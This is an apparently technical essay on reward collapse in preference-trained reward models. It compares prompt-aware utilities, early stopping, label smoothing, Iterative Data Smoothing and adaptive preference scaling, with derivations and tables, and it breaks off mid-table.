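The most evenly spread rewards in the table have the smallest variance. The proposal gives open-ended prompts more evenly spread rewards, so those rewards vary less. This can be confusing because statisticians often use "spread" to mean variance.

The numbers follow from the standard variance of a Beta distribution, $ab/\big((a+b)^2(a+b+1)\big)$, which SciPy's *Beta Distribution* lists among its formulas. With $a = b = (1+s)/2$ it simplifies to

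$$\frac{1}{4(2+s)}.$$

The variance of the rewards is $1/4$ for $U(z) = z$, $1/8$ for $\log z$ and $1/12$ for $-1/z$. Variance measures how far the rewards lie from their mean, so for rewards between 0 and 1 it is largest, at $1/4$, when half are at 0 and half are at 1. Under $-1/z$ the variance is lower because many rewards are close to the mean, but the rewards cover the range evenly, which is what Song and colleagues want for stories.

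The same utility can thus increase one difference between responses and reduce another. For a list of four responses, replacing $U(z) = z$ with $U(z) = -1/z$ opens a gap of 0.32 between the best two, which had been tied, and shrinks the gap between the second and third from 1 to 0.36.

### Finding out a prompt's type

To use a prompt-aware utility, a developer has to know the type of every prompt in the training data. Labellers could supply it, since they already read each prompt before ranking the responses. They could also rate how open-ended each prompt is on a scale, and the developer could convert the rating into a value of $s$ between $-1$ and 1 instead of choosing among three fixed utilities.

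A language model judge could do the same sorting without labellers. A question about a capital city is not hard to tell from a request for a story, and a mistake has limited consequences. If the judge puts a story prompt in the closed-ended group, half of its stories get a reward of 1 and half get 0. If it puts a factual prompt in the open-ended group and two of four answers are correct, the second correct answer gets 0.68 instead of 1. Requests for advice or for a summary would be harder to sort, because some responses are plainly wrong and the rest differ in quality.

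A developer could also estimate how open-ended a prompt is by sampling several responses and measuring how much they differ. Eight answers that all name Wellington suggest a closed-ended prompt, and eight unrelated stories suggest an open-ended one. However, responses can also differ because a prompt is difficult. A hard arithmetic problem may produce eight different answers and look open-ended. A model that has lost variety in its writing may also produce eight similar stories, which would make an open-ended prompt look closed-ended.

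Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, object to this step because it requires knowing the type of question beforehand, which takes extra labelling, and may fail on complex questions with both open and closed parts. Their method learns a scale for each comparison during training, so it doesn't need question types.

Labelling each prompt with its type seems the lesser problem. When a company collects new data, this takes one judgement per prompt, which adds little to the work of ranking several responses. Existing datasets need more extra work because someone has to go back over every prompt, though a language model could do much of it.

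The objection about mixed prompts is harder to answer. Song and colleagues assign these prompts the third utility, the log-sigmoid, because it gives a distribution between the other two. It does so in long lists, but in a list of four responses with $c = 1$ it gives $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, the same rewards as $U(z) = z$. The two utilities first differ clearly at six responses, where the linear utility gives three rewards of 1 and three of 0, and the log-sigmoid gives about $(1, 1, 0.85, 0.15, 0, 0)$. A developer with shorter lists would have to raise $c$ to treat mixed prompts differently from closed-ended ones.

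Even in a long list, the log-sigmoid's reward distribution does not seem to suit a mixed prompt. If a prompt asks for both New Zealand's capital and some stories about it, responses that name the wrong city should presumably get rewards near 0, and the others should get graded rewards above that according to their stories. The log-sigmoid instead puts an equally large cluster at 1, so many different stories get the same reward.

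### One right answer in eight

These optima are all symmetric about one half, which causes the trouble with the mixed prompt. A prompt-aware utility can change how many rewards lie near the ends, but it always puts as many near 1 as near 0.

This affects closed-ended prompts most, although those are the prompts for which Song and colleagues want clear-cut rewards. Suppose one of eight answers about New Zealand's capital is right and the labeller ranks it first. Under $U(z) = z$, the top four answers get 1 and the bottom four get 0, so three wrong answers get the same reward as the right one. A policy trained on these rewards would get no extra reward for preferring "Wellington" to the wrong answers ranked second to fourth.

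The open-ended utility, $-1/z$, would do better on this list. It gives the right answer a reward of 1 and the best wrong answer about 0.88, a small difference in the right direction.

The polarised rewards match the facts only when exactly half of the answers are right. If eight answers are each independently right with probability one half, an even split occurs in about 27% of lists. If the language model answers correctly 90% of the time, it occurs in about 0.5%. Real answers to the same question are not independent, since a model that names the right capital once will usually name it every time, and this makes an even split even rarer.

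The problem would disappear if labellers also marked which answers are right. The developer could then sum only over pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each term is largest when its gap is 1, so the optimum gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, however many there are of each. Any increasing utility leads to this result, including the log-sigmoid at its ordinary scale, so closed-ended prompts with such labels would not need a utility of their own. A list in which all the answers are right, or all are wrong, would have no such pairs and contribute nothing to training.

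## Response length as a known reward

Polarised rewards are right for a prompt only if its responses fall into a good group and a bad group. Preference data can't be used to check this, because the true rewards are unknown. The StackExchange experiment could show that the rewards of different prompts converged, but not how far they were from the true rewards. Song and colleagues had two further reasons for not testing the prompt-aware utility on real data. Most open datasets have too few responses per prompt, usually two. The rankings are also noisy, either because they come from the internet or because ranking is subjective.

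The experiment uses an artificial task in which the true reward of a response is its number of words. The longer of two responses always ranks higher, so every ranking is complete and free of noise, as the theory assumes. The word counts also show how strongly one response is preferred over another, but the reward model never receives this information.

### Building the dataset

The questions come from LongForm, a question-and-answer dataset with long answers. Song and colleagues randomly labelled each question open-ended or closed-ended, then cut its answer to eight different lengths. For open-ended questions, the lengths are nearly uniform between 10 and 80 words, so the eight responses might be the first 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 words of the answer. For closed-ended questions, most lengths are close to either 30 or 60 words, so there might be four responses of about 30 words and four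 of about 60.

The labels are random, so a question's wording gives no clue to its type. A phrase added to the prompt indicates the type instead. Open-ended questions end with "Write the answer in an open-ended way" and closed-ended ones with "Write either a short answer or a long answer".

The dataset has 8,192 training questions and 16 test questions. A ranking of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so the training set has 229,376 comparisons, while the StackExchange experiment had 1,280. The reward model is DeBERTa V3, a pretrained network for classifying or scoring text. Song and colleagues trained it with five utilities: $z$, $\log z$, $-1/z$, the log-sigmoid with $c = 4$, and a prompt-aware utility that is $z$ for closed-ended questions and $-1/z$ for open-ended ones.

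### One curve or two

They had derived the collapse on paper before they saw it in an experiment, and the results matched the derivation. Whichever single utility they used for all questions, open-ended and closed-ended questions ended with nearly the same rewards. These were polarised under $z$ and roughly uniform under $-1/z$. Under the log-sigmoid, the reward distributions of different prompts gradually converged during training, and the final curve was flat at both ends, with two responses at the top and two at the bottom. With the prompt-aware utility, open-ended questions got fairly evenly spread rewards and closed-ended questions got polarised ones. The same patterns appeared on the 16 test questions, which the theory doesn't cover.

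The phrase in the prompt probably helped the collapse carry over to new questions. Under the log-sigmoid, an open-ended response of 30 words ranks sixth of eight and should get about 0.20. Four closed-ended responses of 28, 29, 31 and 32 words might fill the last four ranks, and should get 0, 0, 0.20 and 0.40. A difference of a word or two between closed-ended responses therefore changes the reward as much as a difference of ten words between open-ended ones. The reward model scores each response separately, so on a new question it needs the phrase to determine which scale applies. Without the phrase, it might have given similar rewards to responses of similar length, and the closed-ended rewards would then have formed two clusters even with a single utility.

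### The predicted rewards for eight responses

For the log-sigmoid with $c = 4$ we can calculate the optimum and compare it with the flat ends. Suppose two responses are tied at each end. By symmetry the rewards are then $(1, 1, a, b, 1-b, 1-a, 0, 0)$, and the pushes on the third and fourth responses balance when

$$2U'(1-a) = U'(a-b) + U'(a+b-1) + U'(2a-1) + 2U'(a),$$

$$U'(a-b) + 2U'(1-b) = U'(2b-1) + U'(a+b-1) + 2U'(b),$$

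with $U'(z) = 4/(1+e^{4z})$. The solution is $a \approx 0.805$ and $b \approx 0.600$. It remains to check that the second response really stays at 1. The six responses below push it up with a total strength of 2.56, and the tied top response pushes it down with 2.00, so it does. The optimum is

$$(1,\ 1,\ 0.80,\ 0.60,\ 0.40,\ 0.20,\ 0,\ 0),$$

which has the reported flat ends of two responses each.

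Song and colleagues read the flat ends as confirming their theorem on the share of rewards at 0 and 1. The theorem is too weak to predict them here, since its 3.5% share is less than a third of one response in a list of eight. The direct calculation does predict them, but this is a fairly coarse check, because any scale factor between about 1.8 and 4.7 gives two tied responses at each end of the list. At the ordinary $c = 1$ there would be three at each end, with rewards of about $(1, 1, 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0, 0, 0)$. Song and colleagues say the factor of 4 makes the utility's output span a sufficient range, but it also makes their baseline polarise rewards less than an unscaled log-sigmoid would.

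### Smoothed utilities

Since $\log z$ and $-1/z$ can't be used for gaps at or below zero, Song and colleagues added 0.1 to the gap and continued each function below zero as a straight line with a slope of 1. In place of $-1/z$ they trained with

$$U(z) = \begin{cases} -1/(z+0.1) & \text{for } z > 0,\\ z - 10 & \text{for } z \le 0,\end{cases}$$

and in place of $\log z$ with $\log(z+0.1)$ above zero and $z + \log 0.1$ below.

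These functions still increase everywhere, but they are no longer concave. The slope of the smoothed $-1/z$ is 1 for every wrongly ordered pair, jumps to 100 just above zero, and falls to 25 at a gap of 0.1. Training therefore pushes 25 times harder to widen a correct gap of 0.1 than to fix a pair that is wrong by 0.1. The log-sigmoid with $c = 4$ has a steeper slope for the wrong pair, 2.4 compared with 1.6 for the correct one.

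Even without concavity, training can't settle on a list in the wrong order if each reward can move freely. Moving two neighbouring rewards that are in the wrong order slightly towards each other improves their own pair. Suppose a third response ranks above both and has a higher reward than both. Its reward is closer to the upper of the two, and the slope falls as a correct gap widens, so lowering the upper reward gains at least as much as raising the lower one loses. Similar comparisons cover the other positions a third response can have, so the total always rises. In a real network the rewards share weights, and strong gradients from other pairs may outweigh the weak gradient from a wrong pair. That is unlikely to matter much for counting words, but it could for noisy human rankings.

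Smoothing also changes the optimal rewards. For eight responses, the exact $-1/z$ gives $(1, 0.88, 0.73, 0.58, \dots)$ and the smoothed version gives $(1, 0.91, 0.76, 0.59, \dots)$. With the smoothed version, the gap at either end is half as wide as the gap in the middle (0.09 against 0.18). The effect is larger for $\log z$. The exact function gives the second response 0.94, but the smoothed one has a finite slope at zero and leaves the top two tied at 1.

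The next table gives the optimal rewards calculated for each utility as trained. It lists only the top four because the other four follow by symmetry. It also gives each optimum's root-mean-square distance from two ideal sets of rewards. The first set is evenly spaced, which matches the open-ended lengths, and the second has four ones and four zeros, which matches a closed-ended list with four responses in each cluster.

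| Utility as trained | Top four rewards | Distance from even spacing | Distance from two equal clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| log-sigmoid, $c = 4$ | 1, 1, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| $\log z$, smoothed | 1, 1, 0.85, 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $-1/z$, smoothed | 1, 0.91, 0.76, 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| prompt-aware | as for $z$ or $-1/z$ | 0.04 | 0 |

By this calculation, the prompt-aware utility improves on the log-sigmoid mostly on closed-ended questions, but this benefit depends on the clusters being equal in size. If five of the eight responses have about 30 words and three have about 60, the linear utility gives one short response the full reward. The linear utility's distance from the truth is then 0.35, compared with 0.27 for the log-sigmoid.

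### What the length test leaves open

The experiment shows that a developer who knows the type of every prompt can give the two types different reward distributions, and that the difference carries over to new questions of the same kind. Both results are useful, but the design made them easy to get. The type determined the utility during training, and every prompt, including the test prompts, contained a fixed sentence identifying its type. The utility is not used after training, so a reward model has to infer from the prompt alone which reward distribution to use. In this test it only had to recognise which of two sentences the prompt contained, and real users don't add such a sentence.

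Song and colleagues judge the results by the shape of the curves and report no numerical measure of fit. They could have rescaled the known word counts to the range from 0 to 1 and measured their distance from the learned rewards, as in the table above. This would also have shown how much individual prompts differ, which matters with only about eight test questions of each type. They also did not train a policy on these rewards. They list the effect of such training on a language model's abilities, such as judging its own uncertainty, as future work.

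Swapping the two phrases in the test prompts, with the responses unchanged, would take little compute and would show whether the reward model relies on the phrase. If it does, a 30-word response should get about 0.24 with the open-ended phrase and about 0 with the closed-ended one, and a 60-word response should get about 0.76 and about 1, respectively. If the rewards barely change, the separation would have to come from the lengths themselves, which differ between the two types.

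Another run would delete the phrase from both the training and test prompts. Nothing would then identify the type of a new question, so the prompt-aware utility should no longer separate responses of equal length. With a single utility, the same run would test whether the collapse on new questions depends on the phrase, as suggested above. A third run would keep the phrase but choose the utility at random for each prompt. If the two types still received different rewards, matching utilities to types couldn't be the cause.

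Replacing the phrases with real differences between questions would be the most informative change. LongForm answers could still supply the open-ended half, and the other half could come from questions with one checkable answer. The reward model would then have to recognise the type of question from the content.

### Hand-made rewards for two kinds of query

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) wanted to find out what a good reward model rewards. They wrote simple reward formulas by hand, trained policies on them, and checked whether a strong existing reward model, StarlingRM-34B, also gave the policies' responses higher and higher scores. They treated StarlingRM's scores as the "gold" reward and called the method reverse reward engineering. They also ran a control with random types, in an experiment that went on to train a policy.

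The simplest formula is the number of words divided by 100. A second multiplies this by the share of three-word sequences that are unique, which penalises repetition. A third multiplies the result by a measure of the response's relevance to the query. The last formula distinguishes open-ended from closed-ended queries, which Kim and Seo define much as Song and colleagues do. It is the same as the third formula for open-ended queries, but for closed-ended queries it replaces both length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer.

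GPT-4 sorted the queries into the two types, and Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of the 100 decisions they checked. This is some evidence that a language model can do the sorting that prompt-aware training needs, though roughly one query in six would get the wrong utility.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models for up to 5,000 steps and compared the two rewards every 500 steps on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges responses. The table gives their results for models trained on the AlpacaFarm dataset. The rank correlation is 1 if the gold reward always rises when the hand-made one does. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 also judges the share of relevant sentences. The last column measures how closely answers to other language tasks match the reference answers.

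| Reward used in training | Rank correlation with gold reward | Win rate | Relevant sentences | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | – | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| length | −0.58 | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| length, non-repetition | 0.63 | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| length, non-repetition, relevance | 0.86 | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| by query type | 0.97 | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |
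| by random query type | – | 34.8% | 82.6% | 28.4 |

When length alone was the reward, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then kept falling while the responses got longer. Treating the two types differently gave the highest rank correlation, but each run had only about ten checkpoints, so the rise from 0.86 to 0.97 reflects only a few changes in their order. This approach also lowered the win rate from 41.5% to 37.2%. Its clear gain was on the other tasks, where the policy's score stayed at the starting model's 34.9 instead of falling to 22.6.

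With query types assigned at random, the score was 28.4, so almost half of that gain did not depend on sorting the queries correctly. Any query labelled closed-ended is rewarded for resembling a reference answer and not for length, which may help whatever kind of query it is. The rest of the gain, from 28.4 to 34.9, required the correct types.

This supports the general idea that open-ended and closed-ended prompts need different rewards, but it doesn't test the prompt-aware utility, because Kim and Seo changed what the reward measures, whereas Song and colleagues keep the same ranking and change only the distances between rewards. The closed-ended formula also needs a reference answer, which gives the policy far more information than a ranking does. The gold reward is also the output of a learned reward model, so it has any biases that model has.

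### Length bias in real reward models

One of those biases may concern length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it alongside preferences for exclamation marks and other formatting features, and says that reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are. The LongForm test is therefore designed to teach a reward model to score responses by length, which developers usually try to prevent.

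Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured length bias in five reward models. One of them, OpenAssistant's 2023 model, is based on a large DeBERTa V3, the same family of networks as in the LongForm test. On a standard benchmark, its rewards had a rank correlation of 0.61 with response length. This correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since longer responses may be better, so they also compared an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems with two correct ones, a concise one (171 words on average) and a padded one (477 words). The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance at choosing the concise solution over the incorrect one, but it chose the padded solution over the incorrect one much more often.

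Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, had the opposite fault. On these problems they penalised padding, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a long correct one. When Fein and colleagues used the five models to score 64 responses to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length within a prompt had an average absolute value of only 0.10. Length still influences current reward models, but less than it influenced the OpenAssistant model, and it doesn't always favour long responses.

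Length is also hard to isolate in real responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word). Responses got shorter, but the Llama model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred without the penalty. They conclude that penalising one feature shifts training pressure onto others that correlate with it.

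The LongForm responses avoid this difficulty because all eight are cut from the same answer and differ in little besides length. Length is therefore a convenient true reward for them, but it is a poor stand-in for quality. If a developer trained a reward model on real stories with the open-ended utility, the model might produce evenly spread rewards by sorting the stories by length. The reward distribution would still look as Song and colleagues recommend. The developer would have to compare stories of equal length, or pad a weak story and see whether its reward rises, to notice the problem.

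## Stopping early and softening the labels

The theory predicts collapse only when a reward model comes close to the optimum on its training lists. Collapse can therefore be seen as a form of overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The obvious remedy is to stop training sooner, which most developers already did before anyone described reward collapse.

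### One pass over the data

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference, but with more epochs the loss on comparisons kept out of training soon got worse. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses, says that reward models tended to memorise their data and that a second epoch caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". Here "collapse" means that the reward model got worse at its task. Cohere does not report whether the rewards of different prompts also converged, as they do in reward collapse. It trained its reward model in two stages, one on about 4 million lower-quality pairs and the other on about 350,000 high-quality pairs.

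The usual advice is still to train reward models for one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that a 72-billion-parameter reward model did best with one epoch when longer schedules were also tried. *RLBFF* (2025) also trained its Bradley-Terry models for one epoch, because such models are known to overfit after that. It trained its generative reward models, which score a response by the probability of the words "Yes" and "No", for three epochs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026), a handbook, recommends only one epoch.

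However, some reward models train for more than one epoch without obvious harm. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, researchers trained many Bradley-Terry models with different settings and picked the best one for each combination of starting model and training data. Eight of the eighteen selected models had trained for two epochs. Extra epochs also didn't necessarily make a reward model worse for training a policy.

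### How close reward models come to the optimum

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a reward model that orders 68–75% of held-out pairs correctly is good, and a higher figure often means that it has overfitted to quirks of the annotation. Collapse requires far fewer errors on the training data. For lists of four, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $c = 1$, putting the two middle responses in the wrong order leaves the list's objective at least 0.26 below its maximum, because the best the model can then do is bring both rewards to 0.5. Most of the dataset would have collapsed at an average shortfall of 0.001, which allows this mistake in at most one list in about 260. After one pass, a reward model probably orders its training pairs better than new ones, but it is unlikely to be that accurate.

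*RewardBench 2* also includes a more direct test, a group of questions called Ties that each have several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread of rewards among the correct ones. A reward model that spaced its rewards by rank alone would pass the second check only if a wide gap happened to fall in the right place. The benchmark's leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on Ties. The score combines both checks, so it doesn't show how often a model passed the second, but scores this high would be surprising if the models had fully collapsed.

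Complete collapse is therefore probably rare in the reward models that developers use. Partial collapse is harder to rule out, because a model's rewards can move towards the common list long before they reach it.

### Is the stopping point arbitrary?

Song and colleagues object that the stopping point is somewhat arbitrary and hard to determine, and that a model stopped early might neglect important features. They say their own method is better than early stopping, but they did not compare it with a model chosen by held-out loss.

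The stopping point is less arbitrary than they suggest. A developer can measure the loss on held-out comparisons and stop when it begins to rise. Stopping after one epoch also makes sense because every comparison in the first pass is new to the model. Each update therefore lowers, on average, the expected loss over all the comparisons that labellers might make, including those on which they would disagree. The rewards that minimise this loss reflect how often labellers prefer one response to another, so they differ between prompts. Later passes lower the loss on a fixed set of comparisons, in which every preference looks unanimous.

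But held-out loss is averaged over all prompts. The best stopping point for factual questions might be too early or too late for stories, and the average would not show this.

The worry that early stopping neglects some features is better founded. If a feature matters in only a few comparisons, one pass may teach the model little about it, which may be why a second epoch sometimes helps. But training to the optimum also fits every mislabelled pair. A prompt-aware utility doesn't prevent this, because it changes the size of the reward gap but still gives the higher reward to the response the labeller chose. A developer could reasonably use both a prompt-aware utility and early stopping.

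Early stopping also does not ensure that different prompts get different reward distributions. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses a reward model that can set each reward freely and starts with all rewards equal. After one update, the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in net wins (wins minus losses). In a ranking of four responses, the net wins are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so every prompt has the same evenly spaced rewards. Since all prompts go through the same updates, they share one distribution throughout training.

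Real reward models, by contrast, start with weights from a language model and use the same weights for every text, so their reward distributions can still differ between prompts when training stops early. These differences may well be informative, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

### A thousand labels and one

Zhu and colleagues explain overfitting with an example of three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first option wins each comparison with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

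If a share $p$ of $m$ labels favours one response, the pair adds

$$m\big[p\log\sigma(d) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

to the objective, where $d$ is the reward gap. The maximum is at $d = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. With about 731 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the estimated gap between the first two options is about 1, which is correct, with a standard error of about 0.07.

With a single label, $p$ is either 1 or 0, so the best gap is infinite unless the rewards are bounded. Training widens the gap more and more slowly, because the slope of the objective, $\sigma(-d)$ if the first option wins, shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. If each step moves the gap in proportion to the slope, the time to reach a gap of $d$ is proportional to $e^d + d - 1$, so a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as long as a gap of 5.

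The third option has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, its learned reward rises without limit above the first option's, and a policy trained to maximise reward would choose it even though its true reward is 0. More data doesn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues show that if the rare pair's share of the comparisons shrinks as the dataset grows, this outcome still has at least a 9% chance for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons.

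Bounding the rewards, as Song and colleagues do, would keep the gap finite, but the single label would still widen it as far as the other comparisons allowed.

The example also shows why stopping early helps. Suppose the third option wins its comparison. The first option then has 461 more wins than losses, the second has 462 more losses than wins, and the third has one net win. After one update from equal rewards, the first option is still far ahead. The estimate is crude because the second and third options are equally good but now have very different rewards.

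With enough labels on every pair, training to the optimum would be safe. Zhu and colleagues restate the standard consistency theorem that, for a fixed set of options and a fixed frequency for each comparison, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones, up to an added constant, as the number of labels grows. Each pair then has its own $p$, so the objective and its optimum differ between prompts. The collapse therefore depends on each pair having about one label and is not a fault of the Bradley-Terry model.

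Repeated labels are expensive. A developer would need about 80 labels per pair to distinguish, by two standard errors, a pair of stories that divides labellers 60 to 40 from one that divides them 75 to 25. At the $2–5 per comparison that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* quotes, each pair would cost $160–400.

The handbook recommends using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% agree. A two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs remain. This filter removes unreliable labels, but also the disagreements that would have made the optimal reward gaps finite and different from pair to pair.

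### Softening every label equally

A cheaper way to keep the gap finite is label smoothing, in which the developer treats each label as slightly uncertain. The preferred response gets a label of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, and the other gets $\varepsilon$. The utility becomes

$$U_\varepsilon(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z) = \log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon z.$$

Label smoothing subtracts a penalty proportional to the reward gap $z$. The utility is then largest at a finite gap, $z = \log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, or about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the rewards no longer need bounds.

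Uniform smoothing keeps the reward gaps finite, but the rewards still collapse because $U_\varepsilon$ is one fixed function of the gap, so every prompt with a complete ranking of the same length has the same optimum. For four responses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the optimal rewards are about $(3.88, 2.54, 1.35, 0)$, plus any constant. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, they are $(1, 0.65, 0.35, 0)$, whether the responses are stories or answers about New Zealand.

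A developer could instead choose $\varepsilon$ by prompt type, which would make the utility prompt-aware. Unlike the increasing utilities that Song and colleagues propose, it would also work on datasets with only two responses per prompt, because $U_\varepsilon$ peaks at a gap that depends on $\varepsilon$. If the allowed range is wide enough, a pair of answers to a factual question with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would have a gap of 4.6, and a pair of stories with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ would have a gap of 0.4.

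### Softening labels pair by pair

Cohere gave different pairs different soft labels. In the second stage of training, it based some labels on the strength of human preferences and others on an ensemble of models. Gold-standard pairs had a label of 0.999, or 0.5 if they were tied. For a pair with label $y$, the optimal reward gap is $\log\big(y/(1-y)\big)$, which is 6.9 for a label of 0.999, 1.1 for 0.75 and 0 for a tie. Even training to the optimum would preserve these differences. However, pairs labelled 0.999 are smoothed uniformly, so they all have the same target gap.

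Iterative Data Smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, produces soft labels during training. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 for the preferred response. After each epoch, the label moves part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The next epoch trains on the new labels. Their neural network experiments used $\beta = 0.7$. The following table gives the new label after the first epoch for three possible predictions, and the optimal gap for a pair with that label.

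| Predicted chance that the preferred response wins | New label | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.965 | 3.3 |
| 73% | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the model's prediction contradicts the labeller's choice, and the label becomes almost a tie. If the model predicted 35% after the second epoch, the label would fall to 0.40 and reverse the original preference. This is useful if the labeller made a mistake, but it can also erase a correct label on an unusual response.

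Two pairs that started with a label of 1 can now have different target gaps, so their rewards need not collapse. The new information comes from the network's predictions, which depend on what it learned from other pairs. If the network could set every reward independently, and each prompt had one complete ranking, all prompts would go through the same label updates and still end with the same rewards. Like early stopping, the method relies on shared weights to separate the prompts.

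Zhu and colleagues first tested Iterative Data Smoothing on 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, using only one random seed. Ordinary training overfitted, while the held-out loss with smoothing kept falling until it converged.

The larger experiment used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model relabelled the comparisons in a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, with each winner drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were then trained on the new labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with Iterative Data Smoothing the loss kept falling.

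They also trained policies using each method's checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, so even the baseline reward model was stopped early. The baseline policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, whereas the true reward with Iterative Data Smoothing kept rising. On a second dataset, of summaries, the reward models had nearly the same held-out loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed considerably.

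This is fairly good evidence that softening labels can improve on early stopping alone. It is weaker evidence about reward collapse, because the paper does not compare the reward distributions of different prompts. The labels also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human preferences may not.

Iterative Data Smoothing still needs a stopping point. In a simplified setting with many noisy labels on every pair, Zhu and colleagues prove that the rewards can stop changing only when they are all equal. Before then, the reward gaps within frequently compared pairs can come close to their true values if the labels change slowly enough. After each epoch of their neural network experiments, they restored the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. They also tried a variant that weights each comparison by the model's confidence. With this variant, the rewards can stop changing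 at their true differences, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the original.

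## A separate scale for each comparison

Iterative Data Smoothing changes the label of each comparison during training. Hong and colleagues leave the label alone and learn a scale for each comparison instead, a method they call adaptive preference scaling. Unlike the prompt-aware utility, it needs no prompt types. If the reward model gives the preferred response a lead of $d$ over the other one, the loss for that pair is

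$$\ell(d,t) = -t\log\sigma(d/t) + \rho t, \qquad t_0 \le t \le t_{\max},$$

where $t$ is the pair's own scale and $\rho$, $t_0$ and $t_{\max}$ are the same for all pairs. At $t = 1$ this is the ordinary log-sigmoid loss plus a constant. With a small $t$, even a narrow gap counts as a clear preference, so training has little reason to widen it. With a large $t$, only a wide gap counts. The first term alone would always favour the smallest $t$, so the second term, with a negative $\rho$, makes larger scales cheaper.

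### Where the loss comes from

The loss comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a limited distance of the observed data. Here the worst case is over a single weight $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max_q\; -qd - t_0\,\mathrm{KL}(q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(q) \le \rho_0.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q) = \log 2 - H(q)$ measures how far $q$ is from one half, where $H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$ is the entropy, which is largest at one half. Without the limit $\rho_0$, and with $t_0 = 1$, the maximum is the ordinary loss minus $\log 2$. The limit adds a Lagrange multiplier that penalizes moving $q$ further from one half, and $t$ is $t_0$ plus this multiplier. Solving for $q$ then gives the loss above, with $\rho = \rho_0 - \log 2$. Hong and colleagues add the upper bound $t_{\max}$ afterwards to keep the scale finite.

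During training, they find each pair's scale before updating the network. The slope of the loss in $t$ is $H(\sigma(d/t)) + \rho$, and it always increases with $t$ unless $d = 0$, so there is only one best scale. They start at $t = 1$ and take a few Newton steps,

$$t \leftarrow t - \frac{H(\sigma(d/t)) + \rho}{d^2\,\sigma(d/t)\,\sigma(-d/t)/t^3},$$

moving $t$ back to the nearest limit if it leaves the allowed range. With $\rho = -0.5$ and a gap of 1, three steps give 0.58, 0.69 and 0.72, and the exact answer is also 0.72. They then hold the scale fixed and update the network's weights. They used three Newton steps for robots and five for language models. The extra computation is negligible next to the cost of training a large network.

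### A jump at 80% agreement

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the best scale and reward gap when a share $p$ of labellers prefers the first response. The best scale is $t_0$ if $H(p) + \rho$ is positive and $t_{\max}$ if it is negative, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the labellers' votes. The best gap is the scale times the usual log-odds, $t\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the loss with $\rho = -0.5$, $t_0 = 0.1$ and $t_{\max} = 5$. With these values, the scale switches at almost exactly 80% agreement. At 79%, the entropy is 0.514, so the scale is 0.1 and the gap is 0.13. At 81%, the entropy is 0.486, so the scale is 5 and the gap is 7.25. The ordinary loss gives gaps of 1.32 and 1.45. Two pairs of stories with almost the same labeller agreement can thus end up with gaps that differ by a factor of 55.

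A second version of the method replaces $\rho t$ with $\rho_0 t^2 - t\log 2$ and needs no upper bound. Its best scale is the larger of $\big(\log 2 - H(p)\big)/(2\rho_0)$ and $t_0$, so the scale rises smoothly with agreement. The table compares the optimal gaps, using $\rho_0 = 0.1$ for the quadratic version.

| Labellers who agree | Ordinary loss | Adaptive, linear | Adaptive, quadratic |
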